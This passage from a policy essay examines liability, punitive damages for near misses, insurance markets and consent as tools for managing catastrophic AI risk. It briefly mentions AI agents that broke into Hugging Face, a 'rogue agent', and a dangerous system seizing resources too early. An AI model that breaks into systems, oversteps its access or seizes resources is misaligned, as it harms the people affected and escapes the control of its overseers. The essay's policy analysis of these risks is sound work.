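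Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also suggests that jurors could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. In the $50 million accident, CT would then equal CP and the award would drop from $100 billion to $1 billion. In his clinical trial example, the jury likewise charges the $2 billion once, without dividing it by the chance that the trial would go wrong. That is right only if some such accident was nearly certain. If its chance was 1 in 100, the developer's expected payment is only a hundredth of the loss it risked.

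### What courts would allow

Judges currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness. Weil thinks most victims of AI could not prove either, and he wants to abolish the requirement. Decades ago, Shavell and his fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky argued for tying punitive damages to the chance of escaping liability, but courts did not follow them. Weil told AXRP that he did not expect to do better than two more prestigious scholars. Many judges see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, and a company that took reasonable care has done little to deserve it.

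Recklessness may be easier to prove than Weil expects. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that admitted it could not control a dangerous model and released it anyway would expose itself to punitive damages under the present rule. Plaintiffs will surely also quote the public warnings of extinction made by people at the leading companies.

Limits on the size of punitive awards are a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against its customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. Utah's courts awarded $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court held that the punitive award violated the constitutional right to due process, and said that few punitive awards well above nine times compensation would satisfy it. A higher multiple might be fair where especially bad conduct had caused little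 financial loss, but a defendant's wealth could not justify an otherwise excessive award.

The table compares punitive damages for the $50 million accident under different limits.

| Limit on the award | Punitive damages after the accident | Expected cost before launch | Share of the $1 billion expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the developer can pay any sum | $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
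| The developer has only $50 billion | About $50 billion | About $500 million | About 50% |
| The jury charges the expected loss once | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| Nine times compensation | $450 million | $4.5 million | 0.45% |

The nine-to-one limit removes almost all of the incentive that Weil's scheme creates. It would leave the scheme intact only for a system whose ordinary accidents were expected to cost at least a ninth as much as its catastrophes, or about $111 million in this example.

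Courts have some precedent for counting harm that never happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million against an oil and gas company, 526 times the $19,000 of harm it had done, partly because its scheme would have cost the victim far more if it had succeeded. The leading opinion borrowed a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. This is very close to a near miss in Weil's sense, but the gunman is plainly reckless, and most AI developers will say that they tested their systems first. In 2007 the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone in Weil's catastrophe would be outside it.

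Legislation could remove part of the difficulty. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that legislatures are more likely than courts to make changes on this scale, and that a statute could announce the rules before the first accident. State lawmakers could abolish the recklessness requirement, and Weil hopes that a clear statutory warning would also ease the due process problem, because companies would know what they risked. That may not be enough, since the justices in *State Farm* objected to arbitrary punishment as well as to lack of notice. According to Weil, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, opposes state action because he fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and handicap small developers.

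Lawmakers could also decide who receives punitive damages, since few people would think $20 million a fair payment for a $100,000 injury. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil discusses sending part of these damages to an AI safety fund, which would leave the company's incentive unchanged.

### Where the incentive fails

The scheme depends on near misses, because if a system behaves well until it can do irreparable harm, nobody is injured early enough to sue. Weil replies that developers need only expect a near miss to be likely, and that a perfectly effective rule might never produce an award. He thinks a dangerous system could well reveal itself, either by pursuing a short-term goal regardless of whether it is caught or by trying to seize resources too early and failing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were caught in roughly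 this way. Weil concedes that if companies are confident of having no near misses, other policies will be needed instead.

The developer also can't pay the full award if near misses are too rare. A company worth $50 billion could pay in full only if the $50 million accident had at least a 1-in-50 chance of happening, since $1 billion divided by one-fiftieth is $50 billion. If the accident is less likely than that, the award exceeds the company's worth and the judgment-proof problem returns.

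Weil also worries that companies will suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk, which his formula is supposed to prevent. If the developer halves the chance of the $50 million accident without making the catastrophe less likely, CT halves, the award doubles to $200 billion, and the expected charge stays at $1 billion. But this works only if the developer can pay. The company worth $50 billion loses everything under either award, so halving the chance of the accident cuts its expected cost from $500 million to $250 million, even though the catastrophe is as likely as before.

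The prospect of a ruinous award could make the company more dangerous before the case is decided. Ramakrishnan describes a firm that has caused a disaster and expects to lose the lawsuit. Since another disaster can hardly make it poorer, it has a reason to take a large gamble that might earn it enough to survive, and in a race to build more powerful AI, the obvious gamble is to go faster.

The award also depends on the jury's estimate of the risk. If jurors put the chance of a $100 trillion loss at one in a million instead of one in 100,000, the award falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. If they put it at one in a thousand, it rises to $10 trillion. Experts' estimates differ by at least that much. Weil argues that every policy on catastrophic risk rests on some such estimate, and that jurors at least know how the system failed. He thinks random errors matter little if they average out,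 because a company responds to what it expects to pay. But they would not average out here, because the company can pay the low award in full but not the high one. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a cruder rule, under which damages rise by a fixed formula with each warning sign present from a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the list arbitrary and doubts that it would leave juries much less discretion.

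Tort law doesn't make a company liable for endangering people by pushing its rivals to hurry. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that holding a company responsible for a competitor's haste would be neither feasible nor appropriate. His scheme would still help indirectly, because a rival that had to pay for its own risks would have less reason to join the race. But it wouldn't deter a foreign rival with no assets in the country where the harm occurs. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce one another's judgments, but admits in his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues that it may not be feasible. Liability has even less influence on governments, because they can often claim immunity from lawsuits and their officials respond more to politics than to damages.

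### What a company would rather not know

A company that tests its product and finds a danger creates evidence against itself. Victims' lawyers can use the report to show what caused the harm and that the company knew, and knowledge makes punitive damages more likely. Ramakrishnan considers this a familiar problem in lawsuits over toxic chemicals and expects it to be worse for AI. Regulators can make a chemical company test its products, whereas the public depends heavily on AI developers to discover what their systems might do.

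The same fear could affect how companies release models. When a developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access, it can keep records that might later prove that a criminal used the model for an attack. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it has no such records, and victims may never trace the attack to the developer. Publishing also gives the developer less control over misuse. Under negligence, the developer has to worry that a jury will call the decision to publish careless. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability removes this deterrent.

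Weil's punitive damages would worsen the problem, because N depends largely on what the company knew. In the example, each additional 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe that an internal test revealed could add $100 billion to an award. Weil partly anticipates this by also counting what the company reasonably should have known, but a victim would then have to show what a test that nobody ran would have found.

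So far the threat of lawsuits has not stopped AI companies from writing things down. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI that draw on a historic paper trail. Families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that it squeezed months of planned safety testing for one model into a week, while the company says it tested the model thoroughly and published the results. Such suits can reveal facts the public would not otherwise learn. Lawyers at every company also learn from them which documents to avoid creating, and that effect will be harder to observe.

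Van der Merwe and colleagues proposed that legislatures require developers to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan has since suggested additional damages against companies that fail to look for harm or disclose it. He would also consider making directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent investigators. He doubts that any of these measures would fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, because a company can still hope that nobody will prove the harm.

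### Centre or supplement

The debate over how much to expect of tort law began in 2024, when van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that it has a useful but subsidiary role. Courts can respond to dangers that rule-makers missed, and many courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Safety rules and lawsuits also support each other, because breaking a rule is strong evidence of negligence, while following it is usually not a complete defence. But they thought tort law moves too slowly, cannot deal with harms such as election interference, and gives a company too little incentive to avoid losses greater than the company is worth. It also relies on each company's own judgement of the danger, so the most overconfident developers may release the most. The three would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

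Weil replied that August that tort law should be the centrepiece. His main argument is that a regulator can make companies follow established safety practices, but nobody has established how to make very capable AI safe, and the people most likely to find out work for the companies. If those companies expect to pay for the risks they create, they have a reason to look for better methods, and to wait when they find none. He also rejected the Price-Anderson Act as a model. He thinks a cap on liability makes some sense for reactors because regulators know how to keep them safe, but for AI it would shield developers from the losses he most wants them to fear.

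He left room for other tools, including subsidies for safety research, limits on publishing the most dangerous models, and compulsory insurance to bring a more cautious party into the decision. Ramakrishnan has moved the other way, and by 2026 he considered prior regulation urgently necessary and thought that lawsuits without it were harmful in some respects.

Ordinary tort law has a large advantage over regulation because it already applies, but Weil's version lacks that advantage. Under present law, his near-miss damages would recover less than 1 per cent of the expected loss in the example. Even without the nine-to-one limit, they would recover about half from a $50 billion company. Recovering that much would require legislators to rewrite the rules on punitive damages and the Supreme Court to accept the result. Legislators willing to do that could also require testing before release,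 so the choice is between two new laws.

Weil's point about knowledge then counts against detailed safety rules, but much less against a duty to investigate and report. An official can demand evidence of what a model can do without knowing how to make it safe. Ball prefers contract, but he and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that the chief task of early regulation might be to reduce uncertainty about the risks, starting with disclosure of developers' riskiest activities. Disclosure alone would not make a company hold back a dangerous model, but it would give jurors some of the evidence they would need to set damages for a near miss.

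## What insurers can and cannot cover

A developer that could not pay a court judgment might buy insurance against one, if somebody would sell it. Insurers refuse many risks. Their usual test dates from 1982, when Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for an insurable risk. (Swiss Re is a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers.) Most of the list comes down to four conditions:

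- The insurer has many customers whose losses are mostly independent.
- It can estimate how often losses will happen and what they will cost.
- It could pay the worst loss.
- It can control moral hazard and adverse selection, which is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most cover.

Adverse selection can ruin a market by itself. Suppose AI mistakes cost the careful half of the firms in a trade $5,000 a year on average and the careless half $15,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It charges everyone $10,000. The careful firms find this a bad deal and leave, so average claims rise to $15,000 and the insurer has to raise its price to match, with only the careless firms still covered.

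Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry think tank. The technology scored worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what customers and insurers know. They admit that such grading is subjective. They also surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Demand was strongest among firms that used AI heavily or had already had a serious failure. This is consistent with adverse selection, though heavy users may simply have more to lose.

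### Why correlation matters

Suppose an insurer sells a thousand companies $10 million of cover each, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of losing the full amount in a given year. The insurer expects ten claims, or $100 million, a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 claims, which is $31 million. An insurer holding $200 million would run short in fewer than one year in 500. If the losses instead come from a shared fault that hits either every company or none, the insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it owes $10 billion.

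An insurer must hold enough money to pay claims before they arrive, and the investors who provide it expect a return on it. If they require 8 per cent a year, each customer pays a premium of about $107,000 when the losses are independent and about $833,000 when they happen together. The expected loss per customer is $100,000 in both cases, and few companies will pay eight times their expected loss for insurance.

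Claims records may not reveal the risk of a fault that hits every insured company at once. If each company has a 0.9 per cent chance each year of a loss of its own, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that hits them all, average losses are almost the same as if each company had a 1 per cent chance of an independent loss. But there is a 97 per cent chance that thirty years will pass without the shared fault, and the insurer will see only scattered, independent losses in that time. In the year the shared fault occurs, the insurer will owe $10 billion.

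A fault at one AI model provider could affect many businesses at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of business deployments depend on three providers. Its 37 co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies. The lead author, Cristian Trout, is from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance.

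### How large a loss the market could absorb

Articles on AI insurance often repeat that insurers could absorb a single loss of $400 million or $500 million. The figure comes from a remark that Kevin Kalinich, who handles cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, made to the Financial Times in November 2025. He was contrasting such a loss with 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* gives both dollar amounts and attributes the loss to one company's misfiring agent. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* gives only the lower amount. Neither report mentions a study behind his estimate. Kalinich had drawn the same contrast a month earlier, without a dollar figure, in Criddle and Harris (2025), *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI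 firms*.

His figure is a broker's judgement of how much insurers would willingly bear, which is far less than their capital. Aon's *Snapshot Guide* put the capital of the world's reinsurers at $735 billion in mid-2025, so a $500 million loss would take less than a tenth of 1 per cent of it. A thousand losses of $400 million would take more than half, and that capital must also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector*, from City St George's, University of London, adds that private insurers can reach their limits even when the whole industry could pay, because much of a clustered loss can fall on one company.

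Leading AI companies already want more cover than they can get. Criddle and Harris's sources said that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, though one of them thought the true figure was much lower. Either amount fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims against the company. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly pirated, and paid part of it from its own funds.

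### The market in 2026

Many companies that use AI have had some insurance for it by accident, because their policies neither mention nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover, and that nobody has priced it. Customers also cannot rely on it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If it means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

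Insurers have started to address AI explicitly in their policies, mostly by excluding it. Optional wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. It was written by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers. Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, September 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to adopt AI exclusions and that state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions. AIG told regulators it had no plans to apply its own but wanted the option.

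At the same time a small market in AI cover has grown up. The table gives examples of both trends.

| Company | What it offers or excludes | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| W. R. Berkley | Proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI | Applies even if AI played a minor part |
| Chubb | Covers some AI incidents | Not events that could hit many customers at once |
| AXA XL | Adds generative AI to cyber policies | Only customers' own models, not services such as ChatGPT |
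| Munich Re | Since 2018, pays if an AI system falls below an agreed accuracy | A separate limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla | Covers errors, invented facts and breaches of regulations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Covers harm by AI agents that pass an audit, with new tests every quarter | $50 million |

Covington's *Who Is Liable When Artificial Intelligence Makes Mistakes* (2026) gives a commercial reading of the exclusions. The law firm's Gretchen Hoff Varner, who has advised insurers on them, compares them to insurers' early response to cyber risk, when they excluded computer losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover.

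Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations, of which 243 offered cover, 127 were unclear and 91 were exclusions. The figure of 243 is an upper limit, because they relied mostly on marketing material and counted a threat as covered if the seller named it. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, which appeared in none of the 3,054 real AI incidents in a companion study they cite. Only three covered fraud with faked voices and video, the most frequent threat in recent incidents.

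No insurance product identified so far covers the failure of one AI model causing losses at many insured companies at once. This risk meets two of the usual conditions for insurance, because the failures happen at random and customers cannot cause them by being careless. But the losses are not independent, nobody can put an upper limit on the total, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover it.

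### Allen's diagnosis and proposals

Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America, and that they are regulating by withdrawal. Many businesses cannot win contracts without proof of insurance, so for them an uninsurable activity is close to a forbidden one. In his view the root of the trouble is that insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. He makes four proposals:

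1. A national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports like those pilots file about near misses, and compulsory reports of severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure.
2. A working group of state and federal officials to judge how broad exclusions should be and to set a deadline for insurers to say whether each policy covers AI.
3. A federal backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many companies at once, which Congress would prepare now and introduce in stages.
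4. Licensed private bodies that check AI systems against a standard. Connecticut has enacted a pilot, to begin in July 2027, in which passing the check counts as evidence in court.

The non-profit Fathom developed the fourth idea and sponsored Allen's research. Allen's claim that uninsurable means forbidden fits small suppliers better than the companies building the models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing with a fraction of the cover they wanted. They also pass risk to others. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous twelve months, except on copyright claims.

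The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. They are probably right about scattered harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice. As Allen replies, better incident data and inspections would speed up that market. But even an insurer that knew everything about its thousand customers could owe $10 billion if the model they all use failed.

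### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to insure the worst and pay for research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, since customers may take less care when someone else covers their losses, so it could increase or reduce harm overall. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm overall when their customers had little reason to be careful before, for example because they were judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they might owe).

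Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets and a product with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. Testing would halve the risk and cost $3 million a year. Without insurance, the firm can lose only its $100 million, so testing would save it an average of $500,000 a year, and it doesn't test. If the firm has to insure the whole loss, a fair premium is $10 million a year. An insurer that can verify the testing will cut the premium to $5 million, so the firm tests. If the insurer can't verify the testing, the premium stays at $10 million whatever the firm does. The firm then wouldn't test even if testing cost only $400,000 a year, which it would have paid without insurance.

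Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that even a crude premium can deter risky activity. If a product earns $9 million a year but its expected damage is $10 million, an uninsured firm will sell it untested, while a firm that must pay a $10 million premium will keep it off the market.

Trout also argues that an insurer covering every AI developer would have a reason to care how each one's safety affects the others. One developer's safety research helps its rivals, and a serious accident at one could bring public anger on all of them. Similarly, a fireproof house also protects its neighbours. The owner ignores that when deciding what to build, but a company that insured the whole street would save money on every house. Trout now works for AIUC, though he did this research before joining.

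The historical record of insurers improving safety is mixed. American fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and refused to cover buildings that broke their codes. Under workers' compensation, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. New machinery could explain some of that fall.

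For cars, he cites insurers' crash-test ratings, their lobbying for airbags, and a 90 per cent drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Insurers can take credit for only part of that drop, through their research and ratings. Deaths per mile had already fallen by about three-quarters between 1921 and 1959, when insurers founded their main road-safety institute, and federal safety standards, seat belts and better roads helped afterwards. Car insurance also seems to have made drivers less careful by weakening their incentive to avoid accidents. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths.

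Cyber insurance is a worse precedent. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers shallow questions about security, and reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. Some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might prove negligence. Trout accepts much of this, but says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login.

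Trout argues for strict liability for catastrophes by comparing factory and cyber insurance. Factory insurers could save money only by preventing injuries, because the employer paid regardless of fault. Cyber insurers could also save money by making fault harder to prove. If AI developers were liable only for negligence, their insurers might likewise spend more on lawyers than on engineers.

AI is also hard to insure because past claims are a poor guide to the risks of the next model. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. Trout argues that insurers can nonetheless attack a live AI system in tests to see how it fails, which they could never do with a reactor. He adds that nuclear insurers managed with very little data. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned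 out to be roughly right, while a government report expected one per 20,000. But insurers can test only what developers let them see. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by Allen, found that the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model left insurers unable to judge what it could do.

### Compulsory cover

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure voluntarily, so several proposals would force them to. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require it of AI companies as they do of nuclear operators. Allen objects that the nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors in known places, while companies have built AI into millions of business processes. This is a good argument against requiring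 cover from every user, but a weaker one against requiring it from the few developers of the most capable models.

Trout prefers a narrower rule that would make a few large developers insure only against catastrophes and forbid them to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. OpenAI has discussed setting one up, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for other risks. A captive moves money from one part of a company to another, so it doesn't spread the loss, and it is unlikely to stop its owner from taking a risk.

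A strict insurance requirement would give insurers a veto. If the law required $10 billion of cover and nobody would sell more than $300 million, the developer could not lawfully proceed. This would resemble prior authorisation, with private companies that answer to shareholders making the decision. Allen accepts that it is uncomfortable to give unelected firms such power over public safety, but thinks that statutes usually come too late. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring no more cover than insurers can supply, but most of the losses from a catastrophe would then be uninsured.

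Insurers' incentive to be cautious is also limited by their own assets. A company with $20 billion that promised to cover a $5 trillion loss would be as judgment-proof as its customer. An insurer would gain nothing by spending money to prevent human extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim and competition would push the premium for that risk towards zero. Compulsory cover could still help indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also make an irreversible one less likely.

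### Industry pools

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI companies would insure one another, and each would pay according to the risks it took. Since every member would lose money on another's accident, they would all have reason to inspect one another and share the cost of safety research. American nuclear operators run such a mutual for damage to their own plants, and Trout credits insurers with part of the industry's improved safety record, though federal inspectors also monitored the plants. If the AI companies refused to form a mutual, he would have the government force insurers to form a joint company that sold the cover.

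A mutual with half a dozen members lacks the many independent customers that insurance normally needs. *Investigating an insurance-for-AI startup*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem with an insurer that sells flood policies for £100, each with a 10 per cent chance of a £600 claim. The insurer expects to make £40 on each policy, but with only ten customers and no reserves it has a 26 per cent chance of going bankrupt, because two floods would ruin it. The post also argues that leading AI companies make poor insurance customers, since they can carry most losses themselves and know more about their systems than any insurer does.

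A small insurance pool of AI developers would spread risk badly, so the case for it depends on whether members would police one another. Nuclear operators could do so fairly easily because they rarely competed for customers. AI developers are racing one another and guard their methods, so each might suspect that an inspection was a way to learn its secrets or slow it down. They might also agree on lax rules that suited all of them.

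Even a large pool would cover only a small fraction of the worst losses. Allen reports that Trout and colleagues outline a first layer of about $500 million in private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. At the value American regulators use, a million deaths represent a loss of $13 trillion, and a $30 billion fund would cover less than a quarter of 1 per cent of that.

Capital markets could provide some additional cover through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use these bonds for storms. Leung and colleagues explain that none exists for AI because nobody has agreed on a measure of model failure comparable to the wind speed that can trigger a storm bond. The length of an outage would be a poor measure, since a brief outage might cause large losses and a long one none. Such bonds would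 also do little to prevent a disaster if investors could only wait to see whether it happens.

### Government as insurer of last resort

A government guarantee could pay far more than any insurance pool. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and frightened insurers into withdrawing cover, as happened with terrorism insurance in 2001. A guarantee could prevent that lost output even if it did nothing to reduce the direct damage.

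Allen proposes a government backstop that, as in the nuclear scheme, would pay only after companies' own insurance and an industry fund had run out, so that companies would still have money at stake. He says that if AI proves insurable without help, the guarantee will never pay out and so will cost nothing. He overlooks moral hazard here, which the Congressional Budget Office saw as a problem in terrorism insurance. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and rate moral hazard highest for a government backstop.

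Lawmakers would also have to define the event that triggers payment. When the NotPetya cyberattack hit the drug company Merck in 2017, its insurers refused to pay, citing a clause about acts of war. The dispute over about $1.4 billion lasted until 2024.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure the losses no private company will cover. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected loss. If the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe were one in 100,000, the fee would be $1 billion. Weil's punitive damages aim to charge the same sum after a near miss, but Trout's fee would be due even if no warning accident ever happened. A developer that could not pay the fee could not start the training run.

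To estimate the odds of a disaster, Trout would survey experts, including the developers. Most of the answers could not be checked, since the disaster may never happen, so he would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and an answer earns a reward if it is more common than respondents predicted. If 30 per cent choose "one in 1,000" but respondents had expected only 15 per cent to do so, everyone who chose it gains. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than other people do, so an honest answer is the most likely to be surprisingly popular, provided most other respondents are honest too. Developers would want to report low risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee and making sure that independent experts form the great majority.

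The method rewards honest estimates, but it cannot make them accurate when nobody knows the risk. If AI experts and skilled forecasters disagreed about a training run as much as they did about extinction in the study by Karger and colleagues, the fee would differ about eightfold depending on which group was surveyed.

Trout's fee shares a weakness he finds in the nuclear scheme. The government once charged reactor owners according to their plants' power output, which he points out gave them no reason to be careful about anything except size. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Unless the survey also rated each developer's precautions, a careless company and a careful one would pay the same for equally large runs, and the fee would discourage large models without making any of them safer.

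The revenue would help to pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. The formula is meant to give more support to research useful to several companies, which is thought to deserve it, but rivals could collude by funding one another's projects.

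In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that compulsory insurance would help to reveal risks and develop safer designs, which would make good regulation easier to write, though he does not expect it to replace safety rules. He concedes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against an existential catastrophe. Their promise to pay would then be worthless, and what he calls insurance would work as a tax on dangerous training. The tax could still prevent harm, because the developer pays before the run begins and might decide that the model is not worth the price. But a developer willing to pay could go ahead even if the people exposed to the risk objected.

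## Whether people have consented to the risk

A developer that pays a fee for a dangerous training run, or promises to pay for any damage, still makes the decision alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that every person has rights that nobody may override for the sake of a greater social good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why society should not let anyone cross the boundaries these rights set, as long as they fully compensate the victim afterwards.

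### Why payment is not enough

One of Nozick's objections to letting people impose a harm and compensate for it later concerns the price. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 a year to send smoke over a neighbour's garden, and the neighbour would accept as little as $300. If he has to ask first, they will settle on a price between the two. If he can compensate her later, he pays $300 and keeps the $700 gain. Nozick saw no reason why the person who acts without asking should always get the best possible price.

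Fear is another reason why compensation may not be enough. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I will pay you $2,000 if I do", he will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger also paid his victim for the fear, nobody would pay the people he frightened but never attacked. Nozick added that money cannot make up for some injuries, and that someone who puts others at risk may be unable to pay if harm occurs. These objections all apply to a developer whose system might kill everyone, and polls suggest that people are already afraid.

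Yet the opposite rule, that nobody may endanger another person without her prior agreement, would forbid ordinary activities such as driving. A driver cannot know which pedestrian he might hit, so he cannot get her agreement beforehand. Nozick therefore allowed compensation afterwards to replace prior agreement for some acts, provided that they cause no general fear and that asking first would be impossible or very costly. He conceded that he had no exact rule for identifying these acts.

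Nozick could not say how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, imposing a tiny expected loss should too. When a life is valued at $13 million, even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected cost of more than a penny. Nozick observed that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as being forced to play Russian roulette with a gun that has enough chambers. Society permits the railway because it is more valuable than the game, so some public body has to judge what is valuable.

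Nozick proposed that people may forbid an act that is unusually dangerous when a particular person does it, such as driving by someone with epilepsy, but must compensate that person if the ban denies them something important that nearly everybody does. He meant this condition to rule out compensation for bans on forced Russian roulette and unusual manufacturing processes, so the public could stop a company from building dangerous AI and owe it nothing. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, calls the solution radically mistaken and argues that its failure shows the limits of reasoning from a world without government.

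### Risks that people impose on one another

The American law professor George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that fairness depends on comparing the risks that the two sides impose on each other. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything unless one of them drives badly. A pilot endangers the people below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so he should pay if he crashes into their house, however carefully he flew. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher traced this principle to Kant and the rival test of reasonableness to utilitarianism.

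Judge Earl appealed to a similar reciprocity in Losee's case, but neither his version nor Fletcher's applies to people who bear a risk without imposing a comparable one. Fletcher's principle fits drivers, who endanger one another, but not a child walking to school. Two competing AI companies impose comparable risks on each other, while a farmer in Kenya who has never used a chatbot endangers neither of them. By Fletcher's test, the companies would owe her compensation for harming her even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

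But the test determines who pays after an accident, and a worldwide catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or be compensated. Equal risks can also be intolerable. If every country raced to build dangerous systems, they would endanger one another equally, and all would be worse off. In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral rationale for Fletcher's principle. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. A developer can avoid the risk by not building a system, but the farmer cannot move out of its range. Who benefits is harder to judge, since the farmer might gain a cure for malaria.

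The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition for most people. Even a pedestrian who owns no car relies on ambulances and delivery vans, though the system would be fairer to her if towns built more safe crossings.

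To meet Hansson's condition, an AI developer would have to show that the gains reach the people who bear the risk, on fair terms, and not only that total benefits exceed total risks. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, might get cheaper groceries from automation and lose his job to it, while facing the same chance of catastrophe as a shareholder who became rich. Governments could give him more of the benefits through taxes and public services, so the condition does not rule out advanced AI in principle, but it makes the developer's permission depend on arrangements that do not yet exist.

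### Judging the risk before or after the accident

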